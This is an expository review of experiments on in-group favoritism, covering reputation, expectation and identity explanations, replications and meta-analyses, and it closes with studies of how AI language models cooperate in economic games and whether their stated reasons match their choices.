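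But the eyes did not make the students more generous overall (p = 0.92). With the eyes present, students gave more to fellow members and less to outsiders, although neither change was significant on its own (p = 0.13 and p = 0.17). The share of students who gave a fellow member at least half rose significantly. Part of the favoritism therefore seems to have come from giving outsiders less, which the reputation hypothesis does not predict.

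Mifune and colleagues say they do not know whether the students thought of the eyes as belonging to their own group. They doubt that the students feared punishment for breaking a norm, because other researchers had found that people in minimal groups do not punish such violations. But they accept that their results agree with earlier findings that people follow social norms more closely when thinking about how they appear to others. If students believed that a good member favors the group, a picture of eyes could have reminded them of that norm. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a concern for reputation.

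### Where hiding membership was not enough

These studies may also be limited by how weakly the students identified with their groups. After the picture test, Mifune and colleagues asked them how strongly they identified with each group, on a nine-point scale. In the first experiment, the average was 4.46 for their own group and 4.25 for the other, and in the second it was 4.51 and 4.21. The differences were statistically significant but tiny. A defender of the identity account could fairly object that such groups hardly test it.

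The objection has some force, but if membership meant so little to people, identity can't easily explain why they favored their group under common knowledge. It matters more whether the pattern would hold in groups that people do care about.

Makimura and Yamagishi (2003), in *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, repeated the experiment of Karp and colleagues with groups whose members had been interacting with one another. This time, participants favored their group even when their own reward did not depend on anyone else. In questionnaires, they said they wanted to benefit fellow members rather than get ahead of the other group. When explaining their choices in their own words, they cited personal ties and liking for particular people more than attachment to the group. The result fits neither expected repayment nor social identity, and it suggests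 that removing the chance of repayment may eliminate favoritism only in groups of strangers.

The other exception came from a 2009 experiment with minimal groups, in which Yamagishi and Mifune had 133 students play a prisoner's dilemma in all-male or all-female sessions. The students first sat in view of one another, and then partitions went up between them. In each of six games, a student had 100 yen and decided how much to pass to a new partner, and the experimenters doubled that amount. In four of the games, the student played with a member and an outsider under each knowledge condition. In the other two, the student did not know the partner's group. After each decision, the students estimated how much the partner would pass to them.

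The table compares the estimates with the decisions. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores typically vary, so 0 means no favoritism. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Extra amount expected from a fellow member, compared with an outsider | Favoritism in giving (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Men, common knowledge | 17.5 yen | 0.68 |
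| Women, common knowledge | 15.1 yen | 0.59 |
| Men, unilateral knowledge | 0.3 yen | 0.46 |
| Women, unilateral knowledge | 0.0 yen | 0.00 |

The first column shows that the manipulation worked. Students expected better treatment from fellow members when both knew they shared a group, but not when only the student knew. Women's favoritism followed the same pattern, but men kept favoring their own group even when they no longer expected better treatment from it. Hiding membership reduced men's favoritism somewhat, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

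Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted this. They argued that men evolved to form coalitions against other groups of men, and that giving to fellow members signals a willingness to join in. They suggested that earlier experiments had missed the effect because the groups included both men and women. However, the decisions here were anonymous and the partner did not know that the gift came from a fellow member, so it could not work as a signal. The explanation again depends on a habit that operates even where it can't achieve anything. A simpler reading is that the men wanted their fellow members to do well. Their favoritism correlated with a reported wish to cooperate with the group (0.33) and less clearly with a wish to maximize the difference between the groups (0.19, not significant).

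The men also did not treat outsiders significantly worse than partners whose group they did not know. The same was true of the women, and of both sexes under common knowledge. In these games, people gave extra to their own group instead of penalizing the other.

### Averaging the studies

Most of this evidence came from one group of collaborators. Mifune and colleagues list nine earlier papers that found similar results by varying what the partner knew. Yamagishi is an author of eight, and the ninth is by Kiyonari, a frequent co-author. The results may still be right, but tests by researchers with no stake in the theory are stronger evidence.

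The economists Guala, Mittone and Ploner ran such a test in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations* (2013), using a prisoner's dilemma with several levels of cooperation and three ways of forming groups. Group membership consistently increased cooperation only when it was common knowledge. When only one player knew, its effect was unsystematic, and one of the three ways of forming groups failed to create a sense of group identity. The results confirmed that common knowledge matters, but the effect of membership did not disappear without it as cleanly as Jin and Yamagishi had reported.

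*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, combined the results of many studies and found that, overall, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, with an average effect size of *d* = 0.32. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about a fellow member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen decision about an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism.

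Balliet, Wu and De Dreu then looked for moderators, features of a study that go with a larger or smaller effect. Favoritism was weaker in situations where the players did not depend on each other, such as dictator games (*d* = 0.19), than in situations where they did, such as the prisoner's dilemma (*d* = 0.42). It was also stronger under common knowledge than under unilateral knowledge, and when players moved at the same time rather than in turn. Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts the direction of all three differences. Like the 2009 experiment, the meta-analysis found that people were favoring their own group, not punishing the other.

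Moderators need careful interpretation because studies are not randomly assigned to conditions. Within one experiment, participants are randomly assigned, so a difference in behavior between conditions must come from the condition or from chance. But experiments with dictator games may also have used different groups, stakes or countries from those with prisoner's dilemmas, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 0.19 and 0.42. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu examined some of these features, including the share of men, the country and whether the groups were natural or created for the experiment, but they could only check features that the original researchers recorded.

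Identity and reciprocity could each contribute to both figures, so the 0.19 can't be treated as the part of favoritism due to identity and the rest as the part due to reciprocity. Some of the 0.19 could come from reciprocity, because a dictator whose recipient knows the dictator's group may still be protecting a reputation. Identity could contribute to the larger figure, because some people in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate out of concern for the group, but only if they don't fear exploitation.

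Even if a condition reliably changes the size of an effect, that doesn't show why it does. Common knowledge of group membership makes repayment possible, but it may also make the shared identity matter more. The preprint *Beyond Reciprocity* proposes that trusting a fellow group member becomes more valuable in itself when both people know they share a group. If so, common knowledge would strengthen favoritism even among people who expected nothing in return.

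The average effect under unilateral knowledge is the most important number for deciding between the theories. The expectation and reputation hypotheses both imply that it is zero, or close to zero if some participants misunderstand the rules. The abstract of the meta-analysis reports only that the effect is stronger under common knowledge, which would be true whether the unilateral effect was zero or just smaller. An average could also hide a difference between men and women like the one in 2009. Combining the men's 0.46 and the women's 0.00 gives about 0.23, which describes neither group.

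Individual experiments that found no favoritism can't settle the matter either, because most were too small to detect a weak effect. In the second eyes experiment, about 31 of the students who weren't shown eyes gave to a fellow member and about 31 gave to an outsider. If the true effect had been 0.19 standard deviations, an experiment of that size would have found a significant difference only about one time in nine. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need about 870 people, half paired with a fellow member and half with an outsider, or fewer if each person made both decisions.

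## Later human studies in which favoritism survived anonymity

Most of the later experiments were larger, and in most of them people kept favoring their own group when their partner did not know their group membership. Some of the researchers had earlier published evidence for bounded generalized reciprocity. Nobuhiro Mifune co-wrote the study with the picture of eyes, and Yutaka Horita co-wrote the one with 89 second movers. Hostility to the theory is therefore unlikely to explain their later findings.

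### Two replications

Kajiwara et al. (2022) sorted students at Kyoto University into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group and had each of them play five prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. In each game, the student chose how much of 300 yen to pass to the partner, who would receive double. The students did not know the first partner's group. In the other four games, they played with a fellow group member and with an outsider, each once under common knowledge and once under unilateral knowledge. The games were hypothetical, and everyone received the same fee. After each game, the students answered questions about who knew what, and the analysis kept the 176 of 180 who answered correctly.

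Under common knowledge, the students gave more to fellow members than to outsiders (*d* = 0.67), as expected. They also did so under unilateral knowledge (*d* = 0.41), which bounded generalized reciprocity does not predict. Hiding the student's group reduced the favoritism by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.001), but most of it remained.

Kajiwara et al. mainly wanted to find out whether people who worry more about disapproval also show more favoritism. If people show favoritism to protect their reputations, the two should be correlated only when the partner can recognize the giver. One questionnaire measured fear of disapproval in general, and another measured fear of disapproval from fellow group members. Under common knowledge, their correlations with favoritism were 0.17 and 0.15, both just significant. Under unilateral knowledge, they were 0.14 and 0.13, both just short of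 significance. The correlations are nearly the same in the two conditions, so they don't show that a link exists in one and not the other. They are also small, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in favoritism. Kajiwara et al. estimate that they would have needed about 350 participants to distinguish a correlation of 0.15 in one condition from zero in the other.

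Horita and Hamada (2024), in *Revisiting the bounded generalized reciprocity model*, tested whether the evidence for the theory would replicate, using a dictator game with 394 people and a prisoner's dilemma with 429. In both games, people favored their own group whether or not the partner knew which group they were in, and fear of disapproval was not associated with cooperation toward fellow members.

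In the dictator game, dictators were more generous to outsiders when both players knew each other's group than when only the dictator did. This fits poorly with the reputation hypothesis, because if people care about their reputation only within their own group, an outsider's knowledge should make no difference. The prisoner's dilemma showed no such increase. Horita and Hamada conclude that worry about a bad reputation may be a relatively unimportant cause of favoritism.

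### When expectations fell but favoritism did not

Imada, Mifune and Shimizu published two preregistered studies in 2024, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The first used a giving game, in which the recipient makes no decision. Participants gave fellow members 21.65 pence more than outsiders under common knowledge and 12.17 pence more under unilateral knowledge. So 9.48 pence of the 21.65-pence gap, or 44%, depended on the recipient being able to recognize the giver as a fellow member, and the other 56% did not. The expectation hypothesis can't explain either part, because the recipient had no way to repay the giver.

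The second study used a prisoner's dilemma and also measured how much cooperation participants expected. Under common knowledge, the gap between what they expected from a fellow member and from an outsider was 39.66. Under unilateral knowledge it was 8.73, a drop of 78%. Participants evidently understood that a partner who could not recognize them had less reason to treat them well. Yet the manipulation did not change how much they favored their own group. If favoritism were proportional to expectations, it should also have fallen by 78%.

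Imada, Mifune and Shimizu still favor the expectation hypothesis over the reputation hypothesis, and the results allow for that. Under the reputation hypothesis, favoritism should disappear once the partner can't recognize the giver, but some remained in both games. The 8.73 figure gives the expectation hypothesis at least some support, since participants still thought a fellow member somewhat more likely to cooperate.

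A small difference in expectations could also produce a large difference in behavior. In the worked example with a premium on mutual cooperation, the player cooperates whenever the partner's chance of cooperating is above 0.5. A player who puts that chance at 0.52 for a fellow member and 0.48 for an outsider will therefore cooperate only with the member, just as a player who puts it at 0.8 and 0.2 would.

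This explanation only works if many participants are close to their threshold, and it would be quite a coincidence if a gap of 8.73 produced the same favoritism as a gap of 39.66. The men in the 2009 experiment had similarly given more to fellow members from whom they expected nothing extra. Together with the giving game, these results suggest that expectations are one cause of favoritism and that people also have some other reason to favor a member who can't recognize them.

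### Expectations in a stag hunt

Expectations are more likely to explain favoritism in a stag hunt, where a selfish player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Imagawa et al. ran such a game online with 287 people in Japan. Two players who both cooperated would get 200 yen each, a player who cooperated alone would get nothing, and anyone who chose the safe option would get 100 yen whatever the partner did. A player who cares only about the average payoff should cooperate if the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Each participant played with a member of their own group, a member of another group, and someone whose group they did not know.

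| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow member | 78% | 81% |
| Group unknown | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

The two columns are almost identical. Participants who expected more cooperation from a fellow member than from an outsider were also far more likely to cooperate more with the member. Participants also divided money between themselves and each type of partner. This measured how much they cared about the partner's payoff, but it did not predict whom they cooperated with.

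This is good evidence that expectations matter in a stag hunt, but the game is designed to make them matter, and Imagawa et al. warn that it may exaggerate their role. Participants also stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have reported a belief to justify their choice. The low cooperation with outsiders was surprising because in most earlier research people treated outsiders no worse than strangers. Imagawa et al. allow that it may be due to chance.

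They also argue that sharing a group with someone is enough to create the expectation. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because participants knew that fellow members could recognize them as members too. The prisoner's dilemma by Imada, Mifune and Shimizu better separates the effect of membership from the effect of being recognized. In that study, 8.73 of the gap in expectations remained when the partner could not recognize the participant, and the other 30.93 depended on recognition. By that measure, membership alone accounts for about a fifth of the extra trust.

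### Reputation among outsiders

Other experiments varied whether anyone would learn what the participant did. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, gave each participant £18 and 40 choices between two lotteries for another person. In many of these choices, the participant had to pay £1 or £3 to pick the better lottery. For example, paying £1 could raise the other person's chance of winning £10 from 20% to 80%. In the first study the other person could win money, and in the second they could lose it.

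On public trials, the recipient would learn both the decision and the participant's group. On private trials, the recipient would not learn that anyone had made a decision. Private trials therefore provide stricter anonymity than unilateral knowledge, which hides only the group.

| How often participants paid to help | Fellow member | Outsider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning money, public | 67% | 58% | 9 points |
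| Winning money, private | 57% | 49% | 8 points |
| Losing money, public | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Losing money, private | 61% | 56% | 5 points |

Being observed made people about ten points more helpful to everyone but barely changed the gap between the groups. Everett and colleagues regard this as clear evidence against the strong version of the reputation hypothesis. Favoritism also did not depend on how much good a payment would do, which they take as a sign that people help their own group by rule of thumb rather than calculating each time.

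Studies of 29 and 30 people are too small to justify the word "clear." They could easily miss a moderate effect of publicity on favoritism, and in the second study the favoritism fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The claim that favoritism survived in private is also based on the overall gap and the lack of a detectable difference between public and private trials, not on a separate test of the private trials.

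Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion from five experiments with about 2,800 people. They proposed that a good reputation is useful among outsiders too, as long as one will have to deal with them again. In their first experiment, participants could give away any of 100 lottery tickets. On average, they gave 34.6 when their future partners would see the choice and 28.0 when it was anonymous, a difference of 6.6 tickets. They gave 31.8 to a fellow member and 31.0 to an outsider, a difference of only 0.8.

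In the second experiment, participants could contribute tickets to a common pot, which the experimenters would increase by half and divide equally among everyone. Contributions were 49.9 when the pot was shared with fellow members and 46.2 when it was shared with outsiders. An audience again raised contributions without widening the gap.

In the remaining experiments, the partner could gossip to people the participant would meet next. In a prisoner's dilemma with minimal groups, the threat of gossip raised the amount passed from 32.1 to 43.6 tickets, and the group membership of the partner and the gossip's audience made no significant difference. The last experiment, run the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, paired Republicans and Democrats with partners from either party. They passed 45.8 tickets to members of their own party and 40.1 to members of the other, and gossip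 again raised cooperation with both.

So people protect their reputations, but apparently with outsiders too, while the reputation hypothesis requires that they do so only within their own group. The experiments also did not support the identity account. In the first two, Romano and colleagues told some participants that they shared 95% of their lifestyle habits with their group and others that they shared 45%. Those told 95% identified with the group more but did not favor it more. However, the manipulation was weak, raising the average identification score in the first experiment only from 2.03 to 2.33 on a five-point scale.

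The stakes were low as well. In the third and fourth experiments, each ticket had a 0.01% chance of winning $2, so all 100 tickets together were worth two cents on average. These experiments varied the audience without hiding the participant's group from the partner, so they test the reputation hypothesis better than they test the expectation hypothesis.

### What else common knowledge changes

Onyul Haque and Leor Hackel of the University of Southern California tested whether mutual recognition makes trusting a fellow group member more valuable in itself. They presented a version of the paper, *Beyond Reciprocity*, at a psychology convention in 2025. In their trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, the trustee, who can reward that trust or keep the proceeds.

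*Beyond Reciprocity* reports three experiments designed to equalize expectations of repayment between groups. Before each decision, participants saw exactly how often trustees from the relevant group had returned trust, and the rate was the same for both groups. Participants still preferred to trust members of their own group. The preference was stronger when they believed the trustee knew they shared a group, although the stated odds of getting the money back were the same.

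If the value people place on mutual recognition explains the increase, a drop in favoritism under unilateral knowledge is weaker evidence for reciprocity than Yamagishi and his colleagues thought. For example, the 9.48 pence of favoritism that disappeared in the giving game could have been there because givers valued being generous to someone who knew they were in the same group.

Telling participants how often trustees return trust may not determine what they expect, though. A participant could accept that the group's trustees return trust 60% of the time on average and still suspect that they return it more often when they recognize a fellow member. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to state the rate for trustees who know they are paired with a fellow member, and then ask participants what they expected.

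### Favoritism without groups

Both main explanations assume that people are reacting to a group. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, tested that assumption in seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people. They kept most of Tajfel's procedure but never sorted anyone into groups. Participants learned only whether another person had made the same estimate of a quantity, preferred the same painting, or got the same result from a coin flip.

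People still divided money unequally. In three of the experiments, which used a simpler task than Tajfel's matrices, they gave 43.1% more to someone who matched them than to someone who did not. Ramsey's *Group bias and discrimination* reports another experiment, in which 238 people worked with individual coin flips and another 238 with groups based on coin flips, with qualitatively similar results.

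Tajfel and Turner had argued that an experimenter has to mention groups explicitly, because people must see themselves as members of separate categories and not just as similar or different individuals. But the classic procedure always varied group membership and similarity together. A boy in the Kandinsky group knew that the other Kandinsky boys were in his group and had supposedly made the same choices as he had. Some of what psychologists have called group favoritism may therefore be a preference for people similar to oneself.

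Ramsey suggests a mechanism from cognitive psychology. People find it slightly unpleasant when two pieces of information conflict, as when the word "red" appears in blue ink, and a mismatch with another person might have a similar effect. In the University of Sydney statement *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), he adds that finding a match may feel pleasant and so lead to better treatment. An experiment in which people divide money can't confirm this hypothesis about the cause.

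A defender of the identity account can reply that people may form groups in their own minds. Someone who learns that they and another person both got heads might think of "us heads" even if the instructions don't mention groups. Blank's objection also applies, since participants who know only one thing about a stranger may assume they are supposed to use it. Ramsey does not claim that groups are unimportant or that individual differences explain everything.

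This result is harder to explain by an expectation of favors from within a group, because the experimenters had not given participants a group whose members could return favors. It could also explain why favoritism would survive anonymity, since a participant who likes people who match them will like those people whether or not they know about the match.

### How much favoritism anonymity leaves

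Dividing the favoritism under unilateral knowledge (or in private) by the favoritism under common knowledge (or in public) gives the share that remains.

| Experiment | Partner knows | Partner does not know | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kajiwara et al., prisoner's dilemma | *d* = 0.67 | *d* = 0.41 | 61% |
| Imada, Mifune and Shimizu, giving game | 21.65 pence | 12.17 pence | 56% |
| Everett and colleagues, winning money | 9 points | 8 points | 89% |
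| Everett and colleagues, losing money | 5 points | 5 points | 100% |

The last two shares are very uncertain because they come from small samples and rounded percentages. The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Imada, Mifune and Shimizu belongs near the top of the range, since hiding the participant's group did not change favoritism there. In the 2009 experiment, the share was 68% for men and zero for women.

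The estimate from Kajiwara et al. is the easiest to check. If individual gifts varied about equally in both conditions, the published test results imply a margin of error from roughly 50% to 73% around the 61%. The percentage also depends on how the gap is measured. The *d* values divide the average gap by how much people's gifts varied. Dividing it instead by how much the gap varied from person to person gives 0.72 without anonymity and 0.57 with it, so 79% remains. Under anonymity, the students favored their own group by a smaller amount but almost as consistently.

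Among people in minimal groups, then, probably more than half of the favoritism survives when the partner can't recognize a fellow member. The remainder may include leftover expectations like the 8.73, a norm of favoring one's own side, and a liking for people who match oneself, so it doesn't by itself measure how much people value their group.

### Why earlier experiments found less

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, Mifune and Yamagishi (2015) had 92 non-students play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group and with an outsider. They favored their own group only under common knowledge, and their favoritism in that condition correlated with fear of disapproval, as the reputation hypothesis predicts. Seven years later, Kajiwara et al. reproduced the correlation, but their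 participants still favored their own group without common knowledge.

Small samples explain part of the conflict. Several early experiments had about 80 participants. With 80 people divided evenly among the four combinations of partner and knowledge, an experimenter would detect a true effect of *d* = 0.41 only about one time in four.

This explanation doesn't work for the 2015 experiment, in which each person met both kinds of partner. If favoritism had been as large and consistent as it was among the Kyoto students, the experiment would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting it, even if only half of the participants had been in the unilateral condition. Either the true effect is usually smaller than in Kyoto, or it varies with the people and the setting.

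The design of the newer experiments could have inflated the favoritism they found under anonymity. When people decide about a member and an outsider in quick succession, the comparison draws attention to the groups, and people who have just favored a member under common knowledge may do the same in the next game to be consistent. Romano and colleagues found some support for this, with slight favoritism toward minimal groups when each person met both kinds of partner, but none in the prisoner's dilemma where each person met only one kind. But people also met both kinds of partner in the 2015 experiment and in the 2009 one, where the women's favoritism disappeared completely, so this can't be the whole explanation.

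Hypothetical payments are another possible cause. The Kyoto students could be generous to fellow members at no cost, and some may have answered as they thought a good group member should. But in the lottery experiments by Everett and colleagues, participants believed they were spending real money, and the gap was about as large in private as in public.

The conflict is hard to explain by people online doubting that their partner exists. People with that doubt would hardly care what the partner knows, but in the prisoner's dilemma by Imada, Mifune and Shimizu, telling participants what the partner knew sharply reduced what they expected from fellow members. Nationality doesn't explain the conflict either, because favoritism survived anonymity among students both in Kyoto and at a British university.

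Yamagishi's view that people protect their reputations out of habit would explain the newer results. But if the habit persists under unilateral knowledge, when the partner does not know the participant's group, the disappearance of favoritism in the early experiments is no longer evidence for the theory. The Kyoto students could correctly state that their partner did not know their group, so if they were acting out of habit, understanding the rules was evidently not enough to stop them.

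## Whether AI agents respond to expected repayment and reputation

Expected repayment can explain favoritism among AI agents only if the agents act on it. Researchers have tested whether they do in games without groups, but the results need careful interpretation because an agent can cooperate for several reasons that look alike. An agent that copies its partner's last move is reacting to past behavior. An agent that cooperates because it thinks its partner will cooperate, now or later, is anticipating. An agent that cooperates more when others will learn of its choice may be protecting its reputation. Reaction alone can't produce favoritism in a new minimal group, because there is no past behavior to react to, so bounded generalized reciprocity depends on anticipation or concern for reputation.

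### Reacting to what a partner did

Most recent models react strongly to how a partner has behaved. In a study from October 2026, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 points and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator 2. The researchers varied three things:

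- **Reputation.** They described the partner as cooperative or competitive, or gave no information.
- **Strategy.** A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating.
- **Emotion.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A competitive partner looked happy after exploiting the model, and a cooperative one looked regretful.

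Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 180 games. On average, they cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The partner's stated reputation had a smaller effect (62% if good, 42% if bad). The faces had no significant effect overall, though they had a small one on Gemini. Three older models, which played 702 games each, responded to the partner's strategy, the stated reputation and the faces. The reputation was always the partner's, so the result doesn't show whether models act to protect their own.

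Not every model reciprocates cooperation. Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection.

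Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found similar variety among five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripted strategies, two generous and two extortionate. The first three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other two are ordinary instruction-tuned models.

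| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners, compared with extortionate ones | Extra cooperation after mutual cooperation, compared with after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | +93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 points | +47 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 points | +9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 points | −28 points |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | +7 points | +14 points |

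An agent may react to a partner's past behavior to secure future cooperation, for example by punishing a defector so that they cooperate again. To separate reacting to the past from trying to influence the future, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, asked small open-weight models for one decision in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally. Some prompts described the round as the last. In a last round, a player earns more by keeping their contribution whatever the others have done, so a selfish player has no reason to respond to the others' record. Yet showing the record lowered contributions by about 16 points among models trained on example answers and by about 12 among models with further training on preferences or rewards. The effect varied so much across the seven model families that these averages are rough, but they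 suggest that some models react to the past even when doing so can't influence anyone.

### Anticipating what a partner will do

An early test of how expected repayment affects AI agents compared two games that differ only in whether repayment is possible. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and several other models of the time 53 invented personas, each with $10. The persona chose how much to send to another player, who would receive three times that amount. The other player could send some of the money back in the trust game but not in the dictator game, and the persona knew this.

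GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game, where the recipient can send money back, and $6.30 in the dictator game, where the recipient can't, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). In an earlier experiment, people sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. By this measure, the chance of repayment accounts for 40% of what people sent but only about 9% of what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 behaved as if it expected repayment, but it would have given most of the money without it. Smaller models, such as Llama 2 13B, did not send more in the trust game.

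The last round of a repeated game is a stricter test, because a player who has cooperated only to benefit in later rounds should stop cooperating then. De Melo and colleagues found that, with generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games, GPT-5.2 in none, and Gemini 3 Flash in 55.

De Melo and colleagues also asked the models before each round how likely the partner was to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 gave an average of 0.88 to partners with a good reputation and a cooperative face. It then defected against all ten of them, so it evidently didn't need to distrust a partner to defect. Its earlier cooperation looks like an attempt to benefit in later rounds, which involves anticipation but not the trust in the partner's present choice that the expectation hypothesis describes.

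Gemini 3 Flash behaved more as the hypothesis predicts. Each cell shows the model's average expectation in the last round with a generous partner, followed by how often the model cooperated.

| Partner's stated reputation | Cooperative face | Neutral face | Competitive face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.00; 10 of 10 | 1.00; 8 of 10 | 0.89; 8 of 10 |
| Unknown | 0.95; 8 of 10 | 0.97; 10 of 10 | 0.60; 2 of 10 |
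| Bad | 0.81; 5 of 10 | 0.65; 4 of 10 | 0.25; 0 of 10 |

Gemini mostly cooperated when its expectation that its partner would cooperate was near 0.9 or above, and mostly defected when it was 0.65 or below. The premium on mutual cooperation in the earlier worked example produces a similar switch. With these payoffs, a premium of 2.25 points would make cooperating worthwhile once the partner's chance of cooperating exceeded 0.8. This match is only suggestive, because the ratings may not be true probabilities, and the reputations and faces could have influenced the ratings and the choices separately.

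Claude's cooperation is harder to interpret. Its average expectations were all between 0.77 and 0.98, so it may have cooperated because it expected cooperation in that round, or because the partner had treated it well for 19 rounds. The only motive the result rules out is hope of later repayment. Simple confusion is also unlikely, because in a variant where cooperating always had the higher payoff, all three of these models always cooperated, while the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time.

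However, a model's behavior at the end of a game can vary. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time at the end. Affonso used different payoffs and model versions, and some of the scripted opponents always defected.

Smaller models show less sign of anticipating future rounds. Liu and colleagues gave them identical records and told them either that the round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. Cooperation was 15 points higher when another round was likely in a game about sparing a shared resource, but differed by 3 points or less in five other games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, while smaller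 ones did not. Even the larger model did not cooperate less in the final round of a fixed-length game. It seems to have responded to the general description of the game without working out what the last round implied.

A small model may also be able to anticipate how its partner will respond, even if it doesn't do so by default. When Qwen3-8B explained its defections in *SODE*, it sometimes compared 3*p* for cooperating with 4*p* + 1 for defecting, as a purely selfish player would in the worked example. This comparison treats *p*, the partner's chance of cooperating, as fixed, although in a repeated game the partner may respond to how the model plays. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not bring the highest total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous partners rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's behavior hardly changed.

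### Protecting a reputation

Jung and colleagues tested whether concern for reputation affects a model's choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The model saw the stranger's recent choices and a public score from −5 to +5. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, with +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. In the other half, they told it the choice was anonymous and would not be recorded.

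A public record raised cooperation by 11.6 points among the three reasoning models and by 3.9 points among the two instruction-tuned ones. The paper gives these results only by type of model, so they don't show whether Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo all responded. With about 1,000 trials for each type, the larger difference is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller one could easily be. The stranger's score had a much larger effect than the public record, with reasoning models cooperating 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often.

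The public condition added an audience, but the scoring rule in its prompt, under which cooperation earns a point and defection loses one, also made cooperation look like the good choice. A cleaner test would include the same scoring rule in both conditions and change only whether anyone would see the score.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, varied how much agents could see of each other's contributions in a longer game. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and decided in each of ten rounds what share of their wealth to put into a pot, which the experimenters tripled and divided equally among them. Each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to its giver. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and some groups included one or two programs that always contributed everything. After each round, agents saw either every individual's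 contribution or only the group's average. The prompt said either that the game would last exactly ten rounds or that it would continue indefinitely. The study ran 108 games with a total of 972 model-driven agents.

In the baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Making individual contributions visible added about 3.1 points per round, which cancelled the decline. The agents may have been concerned about their reputations, but they could also see who was contributing, so they may have been reacting to generous individuals whom an average would have hidden. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show an agent everyone else's contributions while hiding its own from them.

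The best evidence of concern for reputation comes from GPT-4.1. It tended to behave opportunistically, but when contributions were visible and two programs always gave everything, it contributed more than it expected others to. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect". The finding is based on only six games.

After the ten rounds, each agent played once more, with nine strangers and no record of contributions. GPT-4.1 gave very little, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous. GPT-4.1 may have cooperated earlier because it expected repayment or because others were watching, but the new game also left it no past behavior to react to. GPT-4.1 agents from the visible games with two full contributors gave more than its other agents. Concern for reputation alone does not easily explain this, because the strangers knew nothing about them. Hu and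 colleagues report no separate effect of knowing when the game would end, so the experiment gives little evidence about anticipation.

Neither experiment limited the audience to an agent's own group, so even a clear effect of publicity would show only that a model responds to being watched.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The reasons AI models write for their choices may not be their actual motives. Affonso found that Claude models mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, and that Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation until round nine and about defecting in round ten. These explanations fit the choices, but a language model can write such an explanation even when something else caused the choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that sound plausible from those that are faithful to the process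 behind a decision. People, too, can give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched.

Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices in an experiment about affordable housing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose between risky options more like an ideal rational decision-maker would. De Melo and colleagues collected their older models' explanations in separate games from their decisions, but asked the newer models to explain every choice. This could account for part of the difference between the generations.

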